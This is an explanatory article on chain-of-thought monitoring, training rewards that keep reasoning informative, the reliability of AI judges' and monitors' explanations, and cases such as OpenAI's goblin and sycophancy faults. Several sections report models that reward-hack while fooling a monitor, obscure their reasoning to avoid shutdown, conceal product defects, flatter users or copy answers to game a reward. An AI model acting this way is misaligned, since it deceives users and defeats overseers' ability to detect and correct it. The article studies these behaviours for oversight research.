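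### Rewarding informative reasoning

Instead of penalizing what the reasoning contains, a developer can reward it for helping to predict the answer. In the information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues estimate this for each attempt as

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z_i$ the reasoning and $o_i$ the output. The policy writes $K = 16$ chains of thought for each prompt, and the formula compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all 16 chains. Suppose there are only four chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward from this term is $\log(0.8/0.275)$, or about 1.07. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, so a policy that writes careful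 reasoning but always answers −1 gets nothing from this term.

Averaged over many attempts, the quantity estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. The researchers divided it by the length of the output, scaled and capped it, and added it to the rewards for passing the task and satisfying the monitor:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{monitor}} + \min(a\hat{I}_i,\, b)$$

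The constants $a$ and $b$ set the scale and the cap. With this reward, the policy gradually stopped hacking on the programming tasks and never started in mathematics. On the Lean tasks, it hacked much less than before but did not stop. In programming and mathematics, the monitor ended up about as accurate as under a method that rewarded the policy whenever the monitor's verdict was correct. Unlike that method, the new reward doesn't require labels showing which answers really are hacks.

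The result fits the earlier example. Tying the reasoning to the answer makes silent hacks easier to detect, so an ordinary penalty can work. If the monitor caught 50% of silent hacks instead of 5%, honest work would have the highest expected reward once the penalty exceeded 1.4.

Reasoning can be informative about an answer without being informative about cheating, however. If $Y$ is whether the output cheats, and depends only on the output and the prompt, the mutual information splits into two parts:

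$$I(Z; O \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Z; Y \mid X)}_{\text{about cheating}} + \underbrace{I(Z; O \mid X, Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}$$

A monitor looking for cheating can use the first part. But training might raise only the second, for example if the reasoning specified the code's variable names but not whether the code was written for the visible tests.

A policy might also game the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on science questions and told it in the prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning chains with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only 0.9% of cases, and the paper concludes that current models do not seem to game it. The rise in copying makes that conclusion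 less certain, although copying adds little to the reward when the other chains for the prompt lead to the same answer.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a similar reward as a separate stage of training, with no reward for the task or the monitor's verdict. Anwar and colleagues concentrate on the 75% of attempts with the least informative reasoning, so the policy can't do well by improving chains that are already clear. They also limit how much the output may change when the reasoning stays the same:

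$$\max_\theta \; \text{LCVaR}_{0.75}\big(r^{\text{MI}}_\theta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D^{\text{cond}}_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \epsilon$$

In this formula, $r^{\text{MI}}$ is the reward for informative reasoning, and LCVaR restricts it to the least informative share. $D$ measures how much the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in its outputs after a given chain of thought, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on $D$. Without this limit, training could produce a private code in which a harmless phrase such as "let me check" means the policy is about to cheat.

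The researchers tried to repair a model that had learned to hack programming tasks while fooling a monitor. The table gives percentages.

| Training | Answers that hack | Answers that really work | Hacks the monitor caught | Other answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

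Before the repair, the monitor flagged hacks less often than other answers, so a larger penalty on flagged answers would have encouraged hacking. With the full method, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. The version without the limit left even fewer undetected hacks, but more than two thirds of its answers were neither hacks nor working solutions.

The policy wrote more working code, rather than only disclosing the same hacks. Most of this gain came from different reasoning, which the damaged model could already turn into correct code. The remaining hacks were easier to detect, but the monitor still missed most of them.

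The repair worked better on a customer-support model that concealed product defects. The model had read invented documents that described a monitor and threatened shutdown if the monitor detected any reasoning about concealment. It learned to obscure its strategy even though the documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning and no reward was applied to the chain of thought. After the repair, the share of relevant cases in which it denied defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

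When training had shortened the reasoning, it was harder to restore monitorability without making the reasoning somewhat longer again. On one set of science questions, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability, as rated by a language model, and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

The method also helped models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, two monitors used part of a model's reasoning to predict whether its response would be safe. The average of their accuracy on safe responses and their accuracy on unsafe ones rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. Some of these gains may depend on longer reasoning, since chains of thought roughly doubled in length in a separate test on ethical judgments.

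### Which pressures do harm

Training is most likely to ruin an explanation when the policy can get more reward by changing the explanation than by changing its behavior. Penalizing admissions creates this opportunity, and so does rewarding the policy for satisfying a monitor it can fool. Rewarding only the answer is safer, but the reasoning can still stop reflecting how the policy reached the answer, especially when a hack requires no thought. Moderate pressure for brevity seems to leave admissions mostly intact.

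Training can preserve explanations if it gives less reward for uninformative reasoning, as the mutual-information reward does, or if it rewards accurate admissions separately from the answer, as confession training does. Directly rewarding a monitor's correct verdicts worked as a comparison method in the information-theory paper, but Anwar and colleagues report that earlier work found only limited and inconsistent gains.

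Developers may need rewards of this kind even if they never penalize reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But the reasoning of a later model, Astra, contains less incriminating information about misbehavior than earlier models' did, according to OpenAI's system card as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. Better base models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. The mutual-information reward has so far worked in controlled tests on small and medium-sized models, but it is unknown whether it can offset this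 decline in the strongest models.

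## Whether a judge's or monitor's stated reasons can be trusted

A separate judge or monitor has less to gain than the policy from hiding a fault, but the reasons it gives can still be wrong. Suppose a judge correctly rejects the ibuprofen answer that lacks the drug warning, but says the reason is its casual tone. A developer who believes this will change the tone without adding the warning. Even an accurate explanation may not help if the reader can't check it, or if it is so persuasive that she doesn't try.

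### Detecting a flaw and describing it

To study this problem, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize one aspect of a short text and to criticize such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When human writers had made the summaries deliberately misleading, people spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with eight critiques. The critiques helped, but people still missed the intended flaw more than half the time.

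Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to say whether a summary contained a flaw with its ability to describe one. They trained each model on both tasks together, so it had the same knowledge available for each. The models were better at detecting flaws than at describing them, and the gap did not appear to shrink as the models got larger. The researchers took this to mean that models have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into a critique.

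Some of the gap could simply come from models guessing based on length. If most long summaries contain a flaw, a model can do fairly well by answering yes for the long ones. It would not need to notice any specific flaw, so it could have no hidden diagnosis to report.

Critics can also report flaws that don't exist. The 2022 models had to write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one. To screen out invented flaws, the researchers could use the model's estimates of whether the summary had any flaw and whether a particular critique was valid and helpful. If a developer shows readers only the critiques that score above a threshold, raising the threshold tends to remove more invented flaws but also more real ones.

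Suppose a critic produces 100 criticisms, 30 of which are valid. A strict threshold might keep 15 valid criticisms and 3 false ones, so the reader can trust most of what she sees but doesn't see half of the valid ones. A loose threshold might keep 27 valid criticisms and 33 false ones. The loose threshold is better if she can check each criticism in seconds by running a test, and the strict one is better if each check takes an hour.

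### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

More recent judges also reach correct verdicts without identifying the fault. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Developers usually train these judges by rewarding only the correct choice, which a judge can guess half the time.

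Suppose a judge finds the decisive fault in 60% of pairs, always chooses correctly when it does, and guesses the rest of the time. It is right in

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$$

of cases, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. Training rewards the critiques that accompany those guesses as much as the sound ones.

The researchers found similar proportions on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. Critiques were flawed in 26.1% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% of those from a specialized judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge wrote that both answers were factually correct and picked the better-structured one. The human rater picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

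Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the human rater's and counted it as flawed if the two didn't match. The true rates of flawed critiques may be lower, since a judge can notice a real fault that the rater overlooked. But this comparison was more reliable than asking a model directly whether a critique was sound. On 49 critiques that the researchers labeled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct on 36 when it assessed the critique directly and on 45 when it compared the critique's main points with the rater's. GPT-5 mini was correct on 24 and 42, respectively. Shao and colleagues used direct assessment when they had a second model check their proof verifier's analyses, although an invented error in a proof may be easier to recognize than a weak criticism of an essay.

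Wang and colleagues use the human critiques to change the judge's reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\, b & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $b$ is 1 if the judge's main points are similar enough to the rater's and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, between 0 and 1. The measure of similarity is

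$$S = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

where $p$ is the share of the judge's points that match the rater's and $q$ is the share of the rater's points that the judge found. The judge gets the bonus if $S$ is above 0.5.

Suppose the rater named two main faults. A judge that names only one of them has $p = 1$, $q = 0.5$ and $S = 0.67$, and gets the bonus. If it adds two spurious complaints, $p$ falls to 0.33 and $S$ to 0.4, and it gets no bonus. A reward for $q$ alone would treat the two critiques the same, and the researchers rejected it because it tended to cause reward hacking. They also gave no credit for a good critique with a wrong verdict, because giving such credit made the judge less accurate.

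Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward where critiques were missing. They kept updating this model during training because its predictions became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed. The whole method added 26% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% to that of a 32-billion-parameter one.

The gain in accuracy was small. On seven test sets, the smaller judge averaged 61.6% when trained on verdicts alone and 63.4% with the critique bonus. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

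The critiques improved more than the verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its answers to HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, using only a judge's critiques. With the new judge's critiques, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the verdict-only judge. The new judge also used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often than the verdict-only judge, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

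Policies also benefited. The researchers trained one policy with each judge and had four other models compare the policies' answers. The policy trained with the new judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. It also wrote shorter answers, so padding doesn't explain its lead. Better critiques therefore seem worth producing even if nobody reads them, although language models, not people, decided these comparisons.

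### Explanations that help a reader catch errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, studied the explanations that models give for their own answers. They call an explanation verifiable if it helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. A rater first judges the answer alone. A rater then judges the answer with its explanation, and the score is

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

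Each $v$ is the share of judgments that are correct once the explanation is available. FP covers wrong answers that the first judgment accepted, and TN covers those it rejected. FN covers right answers that the first judgment rejected, and TP covers those it accepted. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time. But that rater scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, so $v_{\text{bal}}$ is 0.5.

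Training that made models more accurate did little for this score. Between the initial version and final release of Tulu 3.1, an open 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by up to 56 percentage points, while $v_{\text{bal}}$ hardly changed. One stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers, made errors harder to catch. Before this stage, raters given the explanation caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first; after it, they caught 60.2%. The researchers suggest that this training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent and removes clues to the error.

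Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest verifiability scores. This may be partly because strong models make mistakes mainly on hard questions, where a rater would have trouble catching them however well the model explained itself. Sorting answers by the first judgment controls for difficulty only roughly. There is good evidence that accuracy doesn't ensure verifiability, but weaker evidence that greater capability reduces it.

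Most of these tests used language models as raters, but 19 students also judged answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. That difference could easily be chance in such a small study, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped.

Rewriting explanations in a clearer style didn't help either. On grade-school mathematics, simplifying the language, numbering the steps and making the prose more professional all lowered the score for each of three models. Making explanations sound less certain when the model had low confidence also helped little, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested highly rated explanations of forecasts on five practical tasks and found that explanations can be rated highly without being useful, though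 it too used language models in place of human readers.

The methods that worked added information to the explanation. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare a solution with several alternatives and rewrite the explanation to mention any disagreements. This raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. It did not work reliably for factual questions, so there they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. For the ibuprofen answer, a link to a table of drug interactions would probably help a reader more than a better-written justification.

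### Sorting a monitor's alarms

Monitors depend heavily on readers who can tell right from wrong verdicts, because most of a monitor's alarms may be false even if it is very accurate. Suppose an agent takes one bad action in every 1,000. A monitor catches 95% of bad actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

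In 100,000 actions, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 bad ones and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. Catching every bad action would barely change that percentage. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to compare monitors when bad actions are this rare. The monitor in the example is right about 99.0% of actions, while one that never raises an alarm is right about 99.9%. A better measure multiplies the share of bad actions caught by the share of good actions cleared. That gives 0.95 × 0.99, or 0.94, for the first monitor and 0 for the second. But this measure doesn't depend on how common bad actions are, so a developer also has to estimate how many false alarms reviewers would face.

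Explanations can make the alarms manageable to review. If a reviewer needs five minutes to investigate each of the 1,094 alarms, the work takes 91 hours. If the monitor identifies the action and the rule it may have broken, and she can check that in one minute, the work takes 18 hours. But she will then look mainly at the problem described in the explanation. Suppose a quarter of the 95 real alarms come with the wrong reason, and she dismisses those because the stated problem turns out to be harmless. The system then stops 71 bad actions instead of 95, even though the monitor correctly flagged all 95.

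An explanation can also make a fault look normal. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) had language models explain to an operator each action of an agent that adjusts electricity generation to match demand in Germany. For ten time steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings, and the agent's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts. Three models wrote 30 explanations during that time without questioning the readings. One explanation described the agent's reaction to a false reading as routine.

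The drift was only about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and the researchers did not test larger drifts or check whether a simple statistical alarm would have detected this one. Their prompt also told the models to explain why the agent chose its action and to focus on practical implications instead of the mathematics. In another test, the models usually justified actions that were worse than an available alternative, but the prompt again assumed there was a good reason for the action. Raval and colleagues have not yet asked the models whether the action fits the evidence. Until someone does, the results are a stronger reason to avoid prompts that assume the agent is right than to conclude that language models can't detect such faults.

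Developers may hand the sorting to another language model, which can misread explanations in the opposite direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzes 4,551 judgments by models that checked whether work complied with rules. The models could always see any evidence against the work. Some of the work came with an elaborate account of how it was done. These accounts made some models confidently reject correct work, but did not make the models miss more errors.

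The accounts changed the reviewers' criterion, which is signal detection theory's term for how much evidence they need before rejecting something, but not their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell good work from bad. A single label removed part of the effect. For a team with 999 false alarms to clear, a reviewer with a lower criterion would leave more of them for a person. The team could not identify the cause from an accuracy figure, because it combines wrongful rejections with missed errors.

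### How explanations affect people's decisions

The best evidence on how people respond to an AI's stated reasons comes from a field experiment with MIT Solve, a program that funds social ventures. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, to decide which of 48 entries in a health competition should advance. The screeners made some decisions unaided. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, either alone or with a written rationale for each criterion. An on-screen timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each entry.

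The program's staff regarded three of the five criteria as factual, including whether the venture had at least a prototype. The other two called for judgment, including whether the entry was good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which screeners did what GPT-4 recommended. For unaided screeners, this is how often they happened to agree with GPT-4.

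| GPT-4's recommendation | Unaided | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Fail on a criterion of judgment | 24 | 44 | 56 |
| **All entries** | **54** | **73** | **75** |

The recommendation alone raised overall agreement by 19 points, and the reasons added only two more. Unaided screeners passed 68% of entries and GPT-4 passed 42%, so they would have agreed about 47% of the time if their decisions had been unrelated. They actually agreed 54% of the time, which is not much higher. The researchers made GPT-4 strict by setting its threshold to match the program's aim of rejecting more than half of the entries.

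The reasons had a clear effect only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a subjective criterion. Screeners then followed its recommendation about 12 percentage points more often than when they saw the recommendation alone. Reasons should arguably have the least influence in these cases, because screeners have no facts to check them against. Experts were no more resistant than the other screeners.

Seeing GPT-4's reasons made screeners agree more with its rejections but did not lead to better choices. In a supplementary analysis with quality ratings from external judges, Lane and colleagues found that screeners who saw only the recommendation selected better entries than either unaided screeners or those who also saw reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version of the study with a similar result. The reasons made screeners less likely to overrule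 GPT-4 when it was wrong, and these screeners rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people classified cases with help from an AI prediction. Adding a written explanation made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, whether or not the explanation was persuasive. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that human judges are hard to help when they can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

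These findings seem to conflict with the 2022 experiments, in which critiques helped people find more flaws, but the tasks were different. A person told that a story takes place in a video game can check the story, while a screener told that an entry is not good enough has only her own impression to compare with 200 words of confident prose. The people in the 2022 study were also looking for flaws rather than deciding whether to accept a recommendation they had already seen.

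The screening study offers some evidence that checking matters. When GPT-4 gave reasons for a rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the entry more were more likely to overrule it. This is only a correlation, and screeners who already disagreed may have gone looking for evidence. In interviews, several screeners suggested that the software should let them form an opinion before showing them the AI's recommendation. Similarly, someone reviewing a monitor's alarms could look at the flagged action before reading why the monitor objected, although she would lose some of the time the explanation was meant to save.

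## Finding and repairing the fault behind a score

The screeners in the MIT Solve experiment had to accept or reject GPT-4's reasons within minutes. A developer who is repairing a model can test an explanation more thoroughly. She can change the supposed cause and check whether the fault disappears, as it should if the explanation is right. OpenAI's published accounts of two faults in ChatGPT show how much the separate parts of a signal help with this.

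### How OpenAI traced the goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

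The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they clustered among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in all other responses. Its instructions included using playful language, which explains some of the difference. But mentions also seemed to grow from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the behavior.

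The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning. It set outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin against outputs for the same task that didn't, and looked at how the reward signals had scored each group. For reward signal $k$, the quantity of interest is

$$\text{uplift}_k = \bar{r}_k(\text{creature}) - \bar{r}_k(\text{no creature})$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the average score from that signal. Comparing outputs for the same task stops easy or whimsical tasks from distorting the result. One signal stood out immediately, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. Its uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward indifferent to creatures would favor them in roughly half.

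OpenAI could identify that reward because it had separate scores from each signal. The totals alone would have shown that training favored the goblins, but not which reward to fix. But the personality reward was itself a single score, so the comparison can't show whether the creatures or the playful writing around them raised it.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but creature mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks the habit reinforced itself because some rewarded answers mentioned creatures, the model then mentioned them more often, and developers used model-written answers as examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

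OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the prompt.

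Having separate rewards shortened the search once it began, but it did not prevent the fault. OpenAI first counted uses of the word only because someone had noticed it, and the repair came about four months after that count. The evidence for the diagnosis is also circumstantial, since the post describes no training run in which OpenAI removed only that reward.

### A release that passed its tests

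A year earlier, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025, changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

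OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.30, and each of three changes raises it by 0.12. Any one change leaves a net penalty of 0.18, but all three together produce a net gain of 0.06, so training starts to favor flattery. A team that tests the changes one at a time will miss this and approve all three.

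The combined metrics did not reveal the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI's live comparisons use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for it. The company had to weigh the favorable metrics against the testers' vague unease. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

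It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems such as deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block launches on qualitative evidence even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model early.

Reporting the existing metrics separately would not have exposed the fault, because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI's diagnosis is also weaker here than in the goblin case. The company calls it an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison of matched outputs linking the flattery to one reward.

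### When a sub-score is worth reporting

If developers add a metric for every fault someone might worry about, some scores may rest on only a few test items, and a developer can end up chasing a weakness that doesn't exist. Educational testers know this problem well, because schools and candidates want separate scores for algebra, reading or science even when the test was too short to measure them reliably.

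*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes guidelines for deciding whether to report a sub-score. A candidate's true score is the average they would get over many equivalent tests. By Haberman's rule, a sub-score is worth reporting only if it predicts the candidate's true sub-score better than the total score does. The total can predict someone's true mathematics score better than their mathematics score does, because the total contains many more questions and therefore less noise, and because people who do well in one subject tend to do well in others.

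Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, set out the calculation. They measure a prediction $e$ of the true sub-score $s_t$ by the share of error that it removes, compared with guessing the average for everyone:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E\big[(e - s_t)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(s_t)}$$

For the best linear prediction, this equals the squared correlation between the predictor and $s_t$. If the predictor is the observed sub-score, the squared correlation is simply the sub-score's reliability, $r_s$. If the predictor is the total, noise in the total weakens the link, and the result is the total's reliability $r_x$ times the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between the true sub-score and the true total. The sub-score is worth reporting when

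$$r_s > \rho^2 \, r_x$$

Suppose a sub-score has a reliability of 0.60, the total has a reliability of 0.90, and their true scores have a correlation of 0.95. The sub-score removes 60% of the error, and the total removes 0.95² × 0.90, or 81%, so the total is the better guide to the skill the sub-score is named after. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) expresses this comparison as the ratio of the first figure to the second, here 0.74, and a ratio below one means the total is the better predictor. With these reliabilities, the sub-score would be the better predictor only if the true correlation were below about 0.82.

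Real sub-scores often fail. The table shows results for a test for future elementary school teachers, with 30 questions on each subject.

| Subject | Error removed by the sub-score | Error removed by the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 71% | 72% |
| Mathematics | 85% | 76% |
| Social studies | 67% | 74% |
| Science | 72% | 79% |

Only mathematics passes. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests, 16 of which had no sub-score worth reporting. Simulations suggested that a sub-score needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other sub-scores below about 0.85.

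The module shows the problem with sub-scores based on few questions by splitting the mathematics and science questions into three equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored at or below the lowest quartile in science, and a school might have sent them all for extra lessons. On the other two forms, 34% and 49% of these candidates scored above that mark.

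A developer could make the same mistake with the five drug-safety criteria in a benchmark for the medical chatbot. If the drug-safety score fails Haberman's test, an unusually low score for one version of the chatbot may be due to chance, in which case collecting new pharmacology data would waste weeks.

She can combine the score with the total instead of discarding it. On the teachers' test, someone with 12 points in mathematics was far below the average of 19.4, but their total of 75 was close to the average of 78.6. Their true mathematics score is estimated at 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the best weighted combination of the two. Such combinations removed more error than either score alone in all four subjects, including the three whose sub-scores had failed.

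Haberman's test is about lasting strengths and weaknesses, but a developer often wants to know something simpler, such as whether one answer contains the ibuprofen warning. A judge can check that, even if five such checks are weak evidence of the model's grasp of pharmacology. The test's result also depends on which models are compared. Training can separate qualities that used to rise and fall together, so a sub-score that was redundant before training may be valuable afterward. For example, the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues studied added disclaimers while its accuracy fell.

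### How reliably models diagnose failures

Even when each criterion has its own score, someone still has to read through the failures, and an agent's record may run to hundreds of steps. Developers increasingly give this work to language models. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, using an agent that answers financial research questions. The agent failed in 20 of 27 attempts on nine questions. One model, the analyzer, read the record of each failure and named the fault. Four other models then read the same records without seeing the analyzer's conclusions, and a judge decided whether each pair of descriptions referred to the same fault.

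| | Analyzer and readers | Readers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Named the same fault | 75 of 80 (94%) | 112 of 120 (93%) |
| Placed it within five steps | 45 of 80 (56%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |

The models agreed well on what had gone wrong and much less on where. A developer could use the diagnosis to understand a failure but would have to search the record for the step to change.

The models reading the records rarely agreed with the paper's classification on what to change. The classification assigned 13 of the 20 failures to the agent's instructions, three to its tools and four to its underlying model. The readers blamed the underlying model in 66 of 80 cases and the instructions once. Galeone and colleagues explain that the two sides were answering different questions. In one case, the agent read a company's 2024 annual report although the 2025 report was in the same search results.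 The underlying model made the mistake, but an instruction to check the year might prevent it. The choice of what to repair therefore came from a rule people wrote in advance rather than from anything the readers saw in the record.

High agreement also doesn't prove that a diagnosis is right, since language models often make the same mistakes and no financial analyst checked these diagnoses. On one question, the analyzer and one reader flagged a possible fault in the benchmark, and for a while the researchers suspected one too. The record showed that the agent's search had returned the right document but the agent had used different figures. In another case, the analyzer predicted that correcting a single decision would fix every later figure, but a second run of the agent had made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks.

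It is similarly hard to locate faults in software testing. When an agent tests a website by clicking through it and can't complete a task, the website may be broken or the agent may have missed a menu. The failure shows only that one route didn't work, although a single success would have shown that the feature works. *DiagEval* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed attempt to plan the next ones. A language model reads the record of the attempt, picks a point to restart from and guesses what caused the failure. The agent then tries another route, looks for hidden parts of the page, or repeats the same steps to see whether the failure recurs.

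The system keeps a score $p$ for the hypothesis that the software is at fault. It starts at 0.5, and each further failure changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ reflects how easily that kind of attempt could fail on working software. If another route fails ($\gamma = 0.6$), the score rises to 0.63. If a search for hidden parts then fails too ($\gamma = 0.5$), it rises to 0.77, which is above the threshold of 0.7, and the system reports a defect. A verified success at any point ends the search with a pass.

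On each of two benchmarks, up to two rounds of diagnosis corrected the verdict on about 60% of the working features that the agent had wrongly failed. Rerunning the test up to twice corrected 28% and 46%. Diagnosis therefore improved the verdicts as well as explaining them, raising overall accuracy from 69.9% to 78.3% on one benchmark and from 65.0% to 81.6% on the other.

However, the system also passed some broken features that the agent had originally failed. On the first benchmark, it corrected 68 false failures and introduced 26 false passes. This is worthwhile when false failures are common. But if a team's tests fail 10 working features and 100 broken ones, the system would, at the same rates, correct six of the false failures and wrongly pass 14 of the broken features.

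The score $p$ is also unreliable for individual cases. Given one real defect and one false failure, it ranked them correctly 62 to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Hong and colleagues set the values of $\gamma$ by hand and say that the score is not a calibrated probability.

### From diagnosis to repair

Galeone and colleagues also let an automated system act on its diagnoses. In each round, it changed one thing about the finance agent and kept the change if the results on 18 development questions improved enough. The agent's results varied a lot even without changes. In seven identical runs, it met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria, and the cost of consecutive runs differed by up to 17%.

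When the goal was accuracy, the system added rules about ambiguous terms, such as whether "interest" meant gross or net. These rules matched real errors in the development questions, where the agent met 130 criteria, up from 109, a gain of 14 percentage points. No unmodified run had met as many. On nine new questions about other companies, the gain was 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.3 to +7.2, so the rules made no measurable difference.

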